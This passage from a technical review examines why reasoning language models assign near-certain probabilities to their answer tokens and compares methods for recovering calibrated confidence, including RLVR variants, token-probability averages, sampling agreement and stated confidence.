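They then tested whether the model chose the answer token to match the reasoning text. For questions on which the model had chosen one label with a probability close to 1, they replaced its reasoning with reasoning that had led to a different label. The replacement came from another question in the same data set so that its style and format would match. If the token's probability reflected a judgement about the question, the conflict between the question and the text should have lowered it.

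| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, runs above 0.99 | 97.6% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation, runs above 0.99 | 99.8% | 94.6% | 97.2% |
| CommonsenseQA, answers that flipped after the swap | 92.2% | 96.9% | 99.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation, answers that flipped after the swap | 100.0% | 92.4% | 96.9% |

Nearly all the answers flipped to the label that the inserted text supported, and the new answers were again close to certain. Yaldiz and colleagues conclude that the decision token is an extraction step that copies the conclusion from the text without assessing whether it is right.

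After the swap, a harmless message could be followed by an argument that some other message is a threat, and the model would usually still answer "Unsafe". This is strong evidence that the answer token follows the reasoning text even when that text is irrelevant. But Yaldiz and colleagues assume that the mismatch made the model more uncertain internally, and they didn't measure this. The swap is also artificial, because in normal use the reasoning is about the right question, so there is less reason for the answer to depart from it.

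### Removing the answer from the chain

A gentler intervention keeps the model's own reasoning and hides only the answer. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) masked every mention of the predicted answer in the chains of vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and recomputed the probability of the same answer. They measured how well that probability separated right answers from wrong ones using a ranking score that is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one.

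On 3,900 questions, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.141 with the chain intact and 0.475 with the answer masked. Masking the same number of random tokens raised the score only to 0.210, so deleting text alone does not explain the gain. Without a chain, the model scored 0.498. Mentions of the answer therefore caused most of the damage on these questions. The evidence is less clear for mathematics, where masking random tokens made the ranking much worse, probably because it broke the calculation.

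Welch and colleagues also compared four models with and without a prompt to reason, on four data sets each. Each model's weights were the same in both conditions, so differences in training can't explain the results. Reasoning raised the ECE of the answer's probability in 13 of the 16 comparisons. For InternVL3-9B on visual mathematics problems, ECE rose from 0.047 to 0.200, while accuracy fell only from 63.7% to 62.6%. As a chain progressed, the probability of the final answer rose at almost the same rate whether that answer was right or wrong. The four models come from three families, which makes it less likely that what Yaldiz and colleagues found is peculiar to Qwen3.

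### Supervised training compared with RLVR

Yaldiz and colleagues next trained the Qwen3 models in two ways on 500 questions from each task. Supervised training used log loss on the correct label, with no reasoning before it. RLVR let the model reason first and used the usual right-or-wrong reward. They also tested on OpenBookQA and on XSTest, a second set of safe and unsafe prompts, neither of which they had trained on. The results for the 8B model, including a modified form of RLVR with an extra loss on the answer token, were:

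| Test set and measure | Before training | Supervised, no reasoning | RLVR | RLVR with answer-token loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, accuracy | 80.5% | 81.3% | 83.8% | 82.4% |
| CommonsenseQA, ECE | 0.168 | 0.060 | 0.148 | 0.106 |
| OpenBookQA, accuracy | 91.6% | 91.8% | 94.4% | 95.6% |
| OpenBookQA, ECE | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.049 | 0.018 |
| OpenAI Moderation, accuracy | 81.8% | 88.1% | 88.8% | 88.5% |
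| OpenAI Moderation, ECE | 0.173 | 0.039 | 0.107 | 0.071 |
| XSTest, accuracy | 83.6% | 86.8% | 86.2% | 88.7% |
| XSTest, ECE | 0.155 | 0.068 | 0.135 | 0.064 |

RLVR lowered ECE only by making the model right more often. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose by 3.3 percentage points and ECE fell by 2.0. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was accuracy plus ECE, which rose slightly, from 0.973 to 0.986. After supervised training, average confidence was at most 0.873. The RLVR model's ECE of 0.148 was not far below its error rate of 0.162, which is the highest ECE that overconfidence could produce.

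The comparison changes both the training objective and the presence of a chain. With no chain, the answer token's probability reflects all of the model's uncertainty about the answer, so it is more likely to be calibrated under any objective. The comparison does not include the model without supervised training answering immediately, or a supervised model that reasons first. Some of the benefit probably comes from the supervised training, since Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the finished Qwen3 4B poorly calibrated even on immediate answers, though on a different benchmark.

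Yaldiz and colleagues also chose the best checkpoint of each model on the test set, which makes the trained models look better than they are. This selection is unlikely to explain the large difference in ECE between supervised training and RLVR, which appeared at all three model sizes on CommonsenseQA and both moderation sets.

### Why rewards for whole outputs leave the token certain

The RLVR method in these experiments was group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It samples a group of runs for each question, 32 in this case, and compares their rewards. Run i, with reward r_i, gets the advantage

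$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{32})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{32})}$$

Training makes the tokens of a run more likely if the run's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If 24 of the 32 runs are correct, the advantage is 0.25 / 0.433 = 0.58 for each correct run and −1.73 for each wrong one. Every token in a run has the same advantage. A correct answer therefore has the same advantage whether its probability was 0.70 or 0.99, and the reward does not favour the better calibrated of the two.

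Yaldiz and colleagues point out that if the reward were changed to favour runs with suitable confidence, there would be almost none to select. In only 0.15% of the 8B model's runs on CommonsenseQA did the decision token have a probability of 0.99 or below. At that rate, a group of 32 runs contains 0.05 such runs on average, or one in every 21 groups, and many of those may still be at 0.98. The shortage was less extreme elsewhere, with an average of 1.7 such runs per group for the 4B model on OpenAI Moderation.

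Their phrase for what is missing, "calibrated rollouts", is a little imprecise, because no single run can be calibrated or miscalibrated. Training would need low-confidence runs on the questions the model often gets wrong and high-confidence runs on the others. If nearly every run is certain, choosing among them can reduce ECE only by raising accuracy.

Even a model that began with suitable confidence would not keep it under this reward. Suppose that, after chains of a certain kind, option A is right 70% of the time and option B 30% of the time, and that the model outputs A with probability q. Its expected reward is

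$$0.7q + 0.3(1 - q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

which is highest at q = 1. Log loss on the correct label would be lowest at q = 0.7. Yaldiz and colleagues make the same argument in words but did not test it, since they had no model whose answer token was calibrated after reasoning.

Once the answer token is nearly certain, training also has little effect on its probability. Raising the token's logit changes the logarithm of its probability p at a rate of 1 − p, which is 0.3 when p is 0.7 but only 0.01 when p is 0.99. Rewards and penalties for whole runs therefore act almost entirely on the reasoning. This explains how RLVR can improve the answers without changing the confidence distribution.

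### A separate loss on the answer token

Yaldiz and colleagues therefore took the answer token out of the reward and gave it a loss of its own:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(y_d)$$

The first term is the usual GRPO loss with the advantage set to zero on the answer token y_d. The second is a cross-entropy loss on that token alone, with λ = 0.001. Its target gives the run's answer a probability of 1 if the answer is right, and spreads the probability evenly over all the options if it is wrong. The target never drops the chosen answer below an even share because if another option were more probable, the model would output that option by default and contradict its reasoning.

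On CommonsenseQA, the 8B model's ECE was 0.106 with the extra loss and 0.148 with plain RLVR. Its accuracy with the extra loss was 82.4%, 1.4 points lower than with plain RLVR but 1.9 points higher than before training. Across three model sizes and four test sets, the extra loss lowered ECE in all 12 comparisons and gave higher accuracy than plain RLVR in eight. The largest drop in accuracy was 2.7 points, for the 4B model on CommonsenseQA. Supervised training without reasoning still gave a much lower ECE on both data sets used for training, but not on OpenBookQA, where the 8B model trained with the extra loss was better calibrated and 3.8 points more accurate.

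The choice of targets prevents the loss from reaching perfect calibration. Suppose that answers of a certain kind are right with probability a, that there are K options, and that the model can't tell the right answers of this kind from the wrong ones. Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probability equals the average target, which for the chosen answer is

$$a \cdot 1 + (1 - a) \cdot \frac{1}{K} = a + \frac{1 - a}{K}$$

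The second term is overconfidence built into the objective. With two options and an accuracy of 88.5%, as for the 8B model on OpenAI Moderation, this term is 0.058, and the measured ECE was 0.071. With five options and an accuracy of 82.4%, the term is only 0.035, so most of the ECE of 0.106 that remained on CommonsenseQA must have another cause. Training may have been too short or λ too small, or the confidence learned on 500 questions may not have carried over to new ones.

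Yaldiz and colleagues also applied isotonic regression, a much simpler correction that fits a rising curve from confidence to accuracy after training. It did about as well as the answer-token loss. For the 8B model with plain RLVR, it cut ECE from 0.107 to 0.041 on OpenAI Moderation and from 0.135 to 0.016 on XSTest. Across three model sizes and these two test sets, plain RLVR followed by isotonic regression had a lower ECE than the answer-token loss alone in five of six comparisons. Using the answer-token loss and isotonic regression together was best in most cases.

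The confidences could have these low ECEs without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The 8B model's accuracy on OpenAI Moderation was 0.888, and using that number as the confidence for every answer on XSTest would also have given an ECE of only about 0.026. Yaldiz and colleagues show that the answer-token loss spread the confidences over a wider range, but they report no AUROC, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from lower confidence on wrong answers in particular.

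### Whether the uncertainty survives elsewhere

The swap experiment shows what the answer token follows, but it doesn't rule out that the model has other information about whether the answer is right. Probabilities of 0.995 and 0.9999 are both near certainty, but the difference between them could still help rank answers. In Qwen3-8B, Althoubi found that a higher answer log-probability went with right answers when reasoning was off and with wrong answers when it was on. The log-probability is still informative when the correlation is reversed, but no one could use it without first knowing the direction of the correlation in a given setting.

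The masking result also suggests that information about the answer's correctness survives. The chain and the answer were the same in both conditions, yet hiding mentions of the answer restored most of the ranking. The model must have been able to use something in the image, the question or the rest of the chain that was related to whether the answer was correct.

Another approach is to measure confidence before the reasoning reaches its conclusion. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked models yes-or-no questions about blurred pictures of simple objects. For the reasoning model Gemini Flash 3, they stopped the chain of thought 90% of the way through and measured the difference between the two answers' scores there. The answer was more likely to be right when the difference was larger, even among pictures with the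 same amount of blur. Adding the difference to a prediction based on blur alone raised AUROC by 0.029 to 0.072 in four tests, two of them on Gemini. These were short visual judgements, so the result may not extend to long mathematical arguments.

A model's hidden vectors may also carry the uncertainty that the answer token no longer shows. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) describes linear classifiers that use a reasoning model's hidden vectors partway through its output to estimate how likely a given behaviour is later on. They did much better than always guessing the average, which suggests that the model represents something about where its chain may lead. However, the classifiers predicted behaviours, not whether answers were correct. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which a classifier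 given only the model's state after the question could predict success on trivia better than chance, but had more difficulty with mathematics.

A developer can also keep the probability from before the chain. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) presents a model that first gives a probability for each option directly, reasons if necessary, and then combines the probabilities from before and after the reasoning, so it doesn't rely on the final token alone. On the cases where it reasoned, accuracy rose from 57% to 93%, as the model corrected 1,783 errors and introduced 94. These figures don't show how much the earlier probability helps calibration.

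Yaldiz and colleagues draw a conclusion about RLVR in general, but they tested only Qwen models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. Qwen models may also respond unusually to RLVR. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026), RLVR moved the reasoning of small Llama and Gemma models further from ordinary language than supervised training did, but had almost no such effect on a small Qwen model. The comparison by Welch and colleagues covers other families, but it concerns reasoning on request, and its only model trained to reason was also a Qwen3 model.

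Yaldiz and colleagues also limited outputs to 256 tokens during RLVR, whereas Althoubi allowed 32,768. A longer chain might contain revisions and several candidate answers, which could make the final answer token less certain, or it might repeat its conclusion more often, which could make that token even more certain. The measure Yaldiz and colleagues used also requires a decision that fits in one token. In a proof, a program or a long explanation, the claims that could be wrong are spread through the text, so no single token's probability represents the whole answer.

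## Confidence from the whole reasoning text and from repeated samples

The chain of thought has usually settled the answer before a reasoning model writes its answer token, so researchers have looked for a more useful measure of confidence in the probabilities of the other tokens in the chain and in the answers the model gives when it is sampled again. Average token probability over the chain often has a lower ECE than the answer token's probability, mainly because it is lower overall, but it barely falls on questions the model finds much harder. Agreement between samples estimates a more relevant quantity, the probability that the model reaches a given answer, but it takes many times the compute and fails when the samples share a mistake.

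### What an average over a chain measures

Suppose a chain has 100 tokens, and the model gives 99 of them a probability of 1. The other token, where the model chooses between adding and subtracting a number, has a probability of 0.5. The geometric mean is

$$0.5^{1/100} \approx 0.993$$

and the arithmetic mean is 0.995. If the model then writes another 100 predictable tokens to re-check its work, the geometric mean rises to 0.997, although the doubtful choice is the same. Another chain might have no doubtful step but freer wording, with every token at 0.97. Its mean of 0.97 would rank it below the first chain. A low token probability needn't concern the answer at all, since the model may simply be choosing between "so" and "therefore".

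### Token probabilities on mathematics questions

Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tested how well such averages work for five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used three sets of mathematics word problems: GSM8K (grade-school problems), SVAMP (simpler arithmetic) and GSMHard (GSM8K problems with larger numbers). *On Calibration of Modern Language Models*, an abstract from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, appears to describe the same study.

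Their single-pass estimators reuse the probabilities from the original output, so they cost almost nothing. They take either the arithmetic or the geometric mean, over either the answer tokens or the whole response. The multi-pass estimators run the model again, either to ask it whether its answer is true or to see how its predictions change under random disturbance. The table gives the ECE for three of the models:

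| Model and test set | Accuracy | Answer tokens, arithmetic | Whole response, arithmetic | Whole response, geometric | Verification | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 77.5% | 0.218 | 0.124 | 0.092 | 0.055 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSMHard | 25.8% | 0.725 | 0.636 | 0.597 | 0.251 | 0.078 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SVAMP | 82.0% | 0.175 | 0.068 | 0.035 | 0.104 | 0.097 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, GSM8K | 65.0% | 0.304 | 0.253 | 0.219 | 0.315 | 0.168 |
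| DeepSeek-R1-8B, GSMHard | 32.0% | 0.637 | 0.588 | 0.556 | 0.634 | 0.102 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, SVAMP | 72.8% | 0.244 | 0.164 | 0.127 | 0.241 | 0.174 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 95.8% | 0.042 | 0.006 | 0.018 | 0.035 | 0.043 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSMHard | 81.0% | 0.190 | 0.144 | 0.128 | 0.183 | 0.028 |
| Qwen3-8B, SVAMP | 97.2% | 0.028 | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.020 | 0.026 |

For Qwen3-8B, the ECE of the answer tokens equaled the error rate on every test set, so the model was practically certain of every answer. The arithmetic mean over the whole response had a lower ECE than the answer tokens in all 15 combinations of model and test set, and the geometric mean had a lower ECE in 13.

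Ma and colleagues conclude that small differences in probability add up over the chain to a calibrated confidence. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the running average tended to rise in responses with a right answer and fall in those with a wrong one. But the table suggests a less favorable explanation for the lower ECE, which is that average confidence stays near 0.9 whatever the accuracy. If Llama-3.2-3B was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was accuracy plus ECE. Using the arithmetic mean over the response, that is 0.90 on GSM8K, 0.89 on GSMHard and 0.89 on SVAMP. Accuracy fell from 78% on GSM8K to 26% on GSMHard, which has larger numbers, but confidence hardly changed. DeepSeek-R1-8B shows the same pattern, with averages of 0.90, 0.91 and 0.89. The larger numbers presumably make the arithmetic harder but leave most of the wording as predictable as before.

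A nearly constant confidence of 0.9 is well calibrated when the model happens to be right about 90% of the time. The geometric mean's lower ECE on GSMHard is also weak evidence. Ma and colleagues suggest that the geometric mean picks up occasional improbable steps. However, it can never exceed the arithmetic mean, so it will look better whenever a model is overconfident throughout.

The average contains some information about individual answers. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, it had a Brier score of 0.131, compared with 0.145 for always forecasting the model's accuracy of 82.4%. On GSMHard, its Brier score was 0.416, far worse than the 0.228 of a constant forecast. Ma and colleagues report no AUROC.

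### Verification and dropout

To verify an answer, Ma and colleagues show the model its question and response, ask whether the answer is true, and compute

$$\frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True}) + P(\text{False})}$$

The usual method processes the whole response a second time. Their more efficient version adds the query to the end of the original output and reuses the earlier computation, which cuts the tokens processed by 88% on average. Its ECE was as good as or better than the usual method's in 10 of the 15 combinations, but much worse on GSMHard for both Llama models (0.465 versus 0.333 for the 8B model, and 0.481 versus 0.251 for the 3B model). This may be because models are more lenient when the answer appears as their own earlier output, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found with the chat models they tested.

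The other multi-pass method uses dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. Ma and colleagues kept the chain and answer fixed, ran the model over them several times, and measured how much the predictions for each answer token varied:

$$\text{BALD} = H\bigl(\bar{P}\bigr) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(P_t)$$

P_t is the prediction in pass t, P̄ is the average over T passes, and H is entropy. This splits entropy in the same way as for chains of thought, with random disturbances in place of different chains. The confidence is 1 minus BALD, limited to the range from 0 to 1 and averaged over the answer tokens. Despite its range, it is not a probability. For example, if three of five passes give A a probability of 0.99 and the other two give B 0.99, A's average probability is 0.60, but the confidence is only 0.38 with natural logarithms.

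Dropout had the lowest ECE on GSMHard for all five models. However, Ma and colleagues used 100 labelled questions to choose the dropout rate for each model and data set. On those questions, raising the rate from 0.10 to 0.15 raised the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K from 0.159 to 0.510. For four of the five models, they chose a higher rate on GSMHard than on the easier sets. The rate thus serves to lower confidence on hard questions, and it was fitted with labels that the uncorrected estimators did not have.

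Dropout looks much less impressive when judged by Brier score. In 13 of the 15 combinations, its score was worse than that of a constant forecast equal to the model's accuracy. The exact accuracy isn't known in advance, but the 100 labelled questions would give a fair estimate. Dropout also takes about five extra passes, and because the chain stays fixed, it cannot show whether a different chain would have led to a different answer.

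### Correcting the scores afterwards

A developer can use labelled questions to correct a confidence score without running the model again. Besides isotonic regression, Ma and colleagues used Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters, and temperature scaling for the answer tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSMHard, isotonic regression cut the ECE of the answer tokens from 0.622 to 0.064. As few as 50 labelled questions often gave most of the improvement.

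GSMHard required fewer labels than the easier sets because a small sample of its answers contains more errors. Based on its accuracy on each set, Llama-3.1-8B would get about 32 of 50 random questions wrong on GSMHard but only nine on GSM8K. Qwen3-8B would get about two wrong on GSM8K, too few to estimate how often its confident answers are wrong.

A low ECE after correction does not mean that confidence from the answer tokens separates right answers from wrong ones. For Qwen3-4B on GSMHard, isotonic regression cut ECE from 0.298 to 0.077, but the corrected Brier score was 0.217, slightly worse than the 0.210 of a constant forecast. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the corrected Brier score was 0.134, a little better than the constant forecast's 0.145.

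The corrections also transfer poorly between datasets and models. A curve fitted to Llama's answers on GSM8K lowered Llama's ECE on GSMHard from 0.622 to 0.413, but the curve fitted on GSMHard raised its ECE on GSM8K from 0.166 to 0.355. When Ma and colleagues applied the temperature fitted for Qwen3-4B to Llama on GSM8K, ECE rose to 0.824. This equals Llama's accuracy, so its confidence must have dropped to almost zero. The fitted temperature was 3.9 for Qwen and 1.8 for Llama, and too high a temperature spreads the probability over a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens.

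### Agreement between samples

Fresh runs allow the model to take a different route at the doubtful step. If m runs are independent, the share that ends in a given answer estimates its marginal probability p, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

If seven of ten runs give the same answer, the estimated probability of that answer is 0.7, with a standard error of about 0.14. Halving the standard error takes 40 runs in total. Choosing the most common answer after seeing the samples biases the estimate upward. When there are two equally likely answers, the more common one gets an average share of 0.62 in ten runs, although each has a marginal probability of 0.5.

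Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute when chains are long. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Think with Confidence* that majority voting raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition from 68% to 82%, but required 511 extra chains per question and 100 million extra tokens.

Agreement among a few samples is a coarse measure of confidence. With two samples, the share giving the most common answer can only be 1 or 0.5. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three reasoning models on 17 tasks. With a small or moderate number of samples, agreement separated right from wrong answers less well than stated confidence did. Combining the two signals from two samples raised AUROC by up to 12 points on average, and beat either signal alone even when that signal used many more samples.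 Both signals worked better in mathematics than in other sciences or the humanities. Agreement and stated confidence apparently fail on somewhat different questions, so combining them is useful when only a few samples can be drawn.

Drawing more samples doesn't correct an error that the samples share. If all ten runs make the same mistake, the formula above gives a standard error of zero, and sampling 1,000 chains would only estimate the marginal probability of the wrong answer more precisely. When Nakkiran and colleagues tested models that reasoned step by step, agreement was also too low on some mathematics problems and too high on others, so it needs its own correction on labelled questions before it can be used as a probability.

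### Weighting and stopping chains by local confidence

Fu and colleagues tried to improve the vote by looking for weak passages within each chain. They define the confidence at token i from the k most probable candidates for that position:

$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log P_i(j)$$

Despite its minus sign, this score measures confidence. It is high when one candidate dominates, because the others then have very low probabilities. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.31, and an even split gives 0.69. The score has no upper limit, so it can rank chains but can't be read as a chance of being right.

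A mean over the whole chain can hide a bad passage among thousands of confident tokens. Fu and colleagues instead averaged the scores over sliding windows of up to 2,048 tokens and took the mean of the lowest-scoring tenth of the windows. They also tried averaging only the last 2,048 tokens. For each problem, they generated 4,096 chains, drew 512 at a time for a vote, and repeated each vote 64 times.

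Weighting votes by mean confidence over the whole chain changed accuracy by only −0.1 to +0.4 percentage points compared with an ordinary majority vote, across 14 combinations of model and test. Keeping only the 10% of chains with the most confident endings had larger effects in both directions. Accuracy on the 2025 HMMT competition rose from 69.6% to 83.9% for DeepSeek-8B but fell from 92.9% to 88.9% for GPT-OSS-120B. Across the 14 combinations, accuracy rose in 11 and fell in three, with an average gain of about 2.3 points. The competition sets are small (30 problems for HMMT), so one problem is worth more than three points and many of the differences are minor.

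Local confidence can also save computation. Fu and colleagues first completed 16 chains for a question and used their lowest-confidence windows to set a threshold. They then stopped any later chain as soon as a window fell below it, and stopped sampling altogether once the votes agreed strongly enough. This cut token use by up to 84.7%. But removing low-confidence chains means that an answer's share of the remaining votes no longer estimates its marginal probability. If the model repeats the same error with high confidence, selecting its most confident chains can make the agreement even more misleading.

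### How the answer distribution changes along a chain

Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, combined sampling with a close look at a single chain. They stopped the chain c after k tokens, let the model continue from there many times, and recorded how often each answer a came out. This estimates

$$p_k(a) = P(Y = a \mid x,\, c_1, \dots, c_k)$$

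At k = 0, p_k(a) is the marginal probability of answer a, and at the end of the chain it is the probability of a given the complete chain. The definition implies that p_k(a) is the average of p_{k+1}(a) over the possible next tokens. So if the model samples from its own distribution, writing more text does not make any particular answer more probable on average. If an answer's probability starts at 0.6, it will rise to nearly 1 in about 60% of chains and fall to nearly 0 in the rest. A rise in an answer's probability within one chain is therefore expected even when the answer is wrong.

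The team tested 16 models on GSM8K, SVAMP, school science questions and competition algebra, sampling 16 continuations at every sixteenth token. They counted a chain as committed from the point where one answer had at least 80% of the continuations and kept that share to the end. They also classified the routes to right and wrong answers. In a "rescue", the right answer starts behind and finishes ahead. In an "escape", the right answer leads at the start but the chain ends on a wrong one. Models with similar accuracy differed considerably in their mix of routes.

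Entropy alone can't show when the leading answer changes, because a split of 90% for A and 10% for B has the same entropy as the reverse. Instruction-tuned models switched between leading answers less often and committed to an answer earlier than their base versions. More accurate models also tended to commit earlier, though individual chains from the same model on the same task varied more than the averages of different models did.

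Sixteen continuations give a noisy estimate, and the noise probably exaggerates the amount of switching and delays the measured commitment. If an answer's true probability stays at 0.9, its measured share will fall below 0.8 at about 7% of the checkpoints. Over 15 checkpoints, the chance of at least one such dip is about 65%. The method also takes a lot of computation, since a chain of 600 tokens, the limit in these tests, needs 624 continuations. Most of the models were ordinary base or chat models that write short solutions, so the results may not apply to reasoning models with chains of many thousands of tokens.

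### When the answer settles

Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, studied longer chains from five reasoning models. They had the model give a trial answer after each step and found the first one that matched its final answer. Between 41% and 52% of the reasoning tokens came after that point. Much of a confidence average over the whole chain therefore comes from text in which the model re-checks or rephrases an answer it has already reached. That answer may appear in the text thousands of tokens before the model writes the answer token.

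The answer may settle later than the first match, because the model can reach an answer, abandon it and return to it. A trial answer can also match the final one by chance, which would happen a quarter of the time if it were picked at random from four options. The true share of text after the answer has settled is therefore probably smaller than 41% to 52%.

The same team also found that early confidence can be misleading. They stopped the chain the first time the trial answer's average token probability exceeded 0.95. Averaged over five models and five benchmarks, that answer was wrong 44% of the time. This is partly because the rule checks confidence after every step and so stops at temporary peaks. In 42% of the wrong cases, the model would have corrected itself if it had continued.

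Stopping after three identical trial answers in a row was worse: 64% of the answers were wrong, and the model would have corrected 55% of those if it had continued. Consecutive trial answers depend on largely the same text, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between independent chains. Min and colleagues had more success by testing the answer only once the reasoning had begun to repeat itself. Their method used 26.2% fewer tokens on average, with about the same accuracy.

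Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, found that the probability of the right answer often jumps instead of rising steadily. In the two models they examined closely, "wait" tended to introduce a change of approach or a further step before the jump, while after the jump it mostly introduced another check of the same answer.

### Phrases that raise or lower confidence

The wording of a chain also gives some indication of whether the answer is right. Hwang and colleagues measured the probability of various words at the start of a new paragraph. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, "Wait" averaged 15.4% in chains with a right answer and 25.8% in chains with a wrong one, while "Therefore" averaged 4.1% and 1.6%, respectively. These differences probably partly reflect the difficulty of the question, since harder questions lead to both more backtracking and more errors.

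Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, studied which phrases accompany high confidence, whether or not the answer is right. They collected reasoning chains from seven models on 21,500 multiple-choice questions, appended "So, the answer is" to each chain, and took the probability of the chosen option as the confidence. This measure had AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.60. They then regressed confidence on the frequency of phrases of one to five words.

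For a DeepSeek-R1 model based on Qwen, "looking", "options answer" and even "correct answer wait let" were associated with higher confidence, while "perhaps", "consider" and "really stuck" were associated with lower confidence. But so were "denote", "subtract" and "km upstream", which come from mathematics problems, so the regression partly reflects differences in the model's confidence between subjects.

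To test for a causal effect, Ozaki and colleagues told each model to avoid the five phrases most strongly linked to high confidence. ECE fell in six of the seven models and stayed the same in GPT-oss. They then told the models to use those phrases, which should have raised ECE if the phrases caused overconfidence. Ozaki and colleagues write that the models did become more overconfident, but their figures show that ECE fell in five of the seven. In Qwen3, it fell from 0.198 to 0.166 when the prompt discouraged the phrases and to 0.167 when it encouraged them. The extra instruction may have changed the reasoning in ways largely unrelated to those phrases.

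Another test kept the same prompt but lowered the probability of the phrases during generation. This reduced ECE in several models with little loss of accuracy, which is better evidence that the phrases themselves have some effect. Banning them did not reliably improve calibration, and it sharply reduced accuracy in some models, particularly Qwen2.5.

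## Stated confidence in reasoning models, and the effect of longer reasoning

After a chain of thought, a model assigns its answer token a probability close to 1, but the chain itself may contain rejected alternatives, changes of mind and phrases such as "I'm not sure". A model that states its confidence in words or as a number can use these signs of doubt. Researchers disagree about how well reasoning models do this. Some found them better calibrated than ordinary models, while others found them overconfident, and more so when they reasoned for longer. Both can be true, because a model can improve and still be overconfident. But some findings on factual questions do conflict, perhaps partly because the experimenters asked for confidence in different ways.

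### Reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same 32-billion-parameter models. (This is a different team from the one that studied misrouted experts.) The study drew 1,000 questions from each of six sets. Two of them, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, contain short factual questions. The other four are the mathematics and non-mathematics parts of MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, two collections of hard multiple-choice questions.

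Every model received the same instructions. It had to work out an answer step by step, assess its confidence in that answer, and then choose one of ten categories, from "Almost no chance" (0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). Some of the reasoning models rarely assessed their own confidence, so the researchers inserted a sentence that started them on it. The results on the factual questions, leaving out Qwen3, were:

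| Model | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA accuracy | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct (ordinary) | 71.8% | 0.129 | 0.769 | 51.7% | 0.297 | 0.720 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen (reasoning) | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 | 49.1% | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| OR1-Preview (reasoning) | 73.8% | 0.052 | 0.795 | 47.0% | 0.219 | 0.759 |
| QwQ (reasoning) | 76.8% | 0.063 | 0.807 | 53.5% | 0.226 | 0.757 |
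| GLM-4 (ordinary) | 81.4% | 0.084 | 0.675 | 64.0% | 0.246 | 0.643 |
| GLM-Z1 (reasoning) | 82.4% | 0.029 | 0.777 | 57.0% | 0.209 | 0.721 |
| EXAONE-3.5 (ordinary) | 71.5% | 0.130 | 0.749 | 51.1% | 0.302 | 0.721 |
| EXAONE-Deep (reasoning) | 68.7% | 0.104 | 0.763 | 45.2% | 0.288 | 0.743 |

Higher accuracy can't explain these gains, since GLM-Z1 was seven points less accurate than GLM-4 on NonambigQA and its ECE was still 0.037 lower. The reasoning models stated lower confidence. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-Instruct chose one of two high confidence categories, centred on 85% and 95%, for more than 80% of the questions, whereas R1-Distill-Qwen used a wider range. The smallest differences may be noise. When Yoon and colleagues resampled the TriviaQA questions, ECE varied with a standard deviation of about 0.015, more than half the difference between the two EXAONE models.

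Higher accuracy explains some of the calibration gains on the harder multiple-choice sets. On the mathematics part of SuperGPQA, R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE was 0.115 lower than Qwen2.5-Instruct's, but its accuracy was also 10.7 points higher. On the other part of SuperGPQA, its ECE was 0.186 lower and its accuracy only 6.8 points higher, so most of that gain came from lower confidence.

Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning model did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. In the other three, the ordinary model had the higher AUROC. They attribute this to the multiple-choice format, in which an ordinary model tended to report 95% confidence when its own answer was among the options and 85% when it chose the nearest option instead. Their full results contain a fourth exception, on MMLU-Pro mathematics, where Qwen2.5-Instruct had a lower ECE (0.094) than R1-Distill-Qwen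 (0.105).

Among the six models, the figures for QwQ and for Qwen3 in reasoning mode are identical to three decimal places on every measure and all six question sets, so one row is almost certainly a copy of the other. Without the duplicate, the count is 26 of 30. The duplication matters because Qwen3 can run with or without reasoning on the same weights, which makes it the cleanest comparison. Qwen3 has its own figures in a separate test, where the models saw only category names and no probabilities. Its ECE on TriviaQA in that test was 0.079 with reasoning and 0.169 without, so the direction of the result probably holds.

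### Which parts of the chain matter

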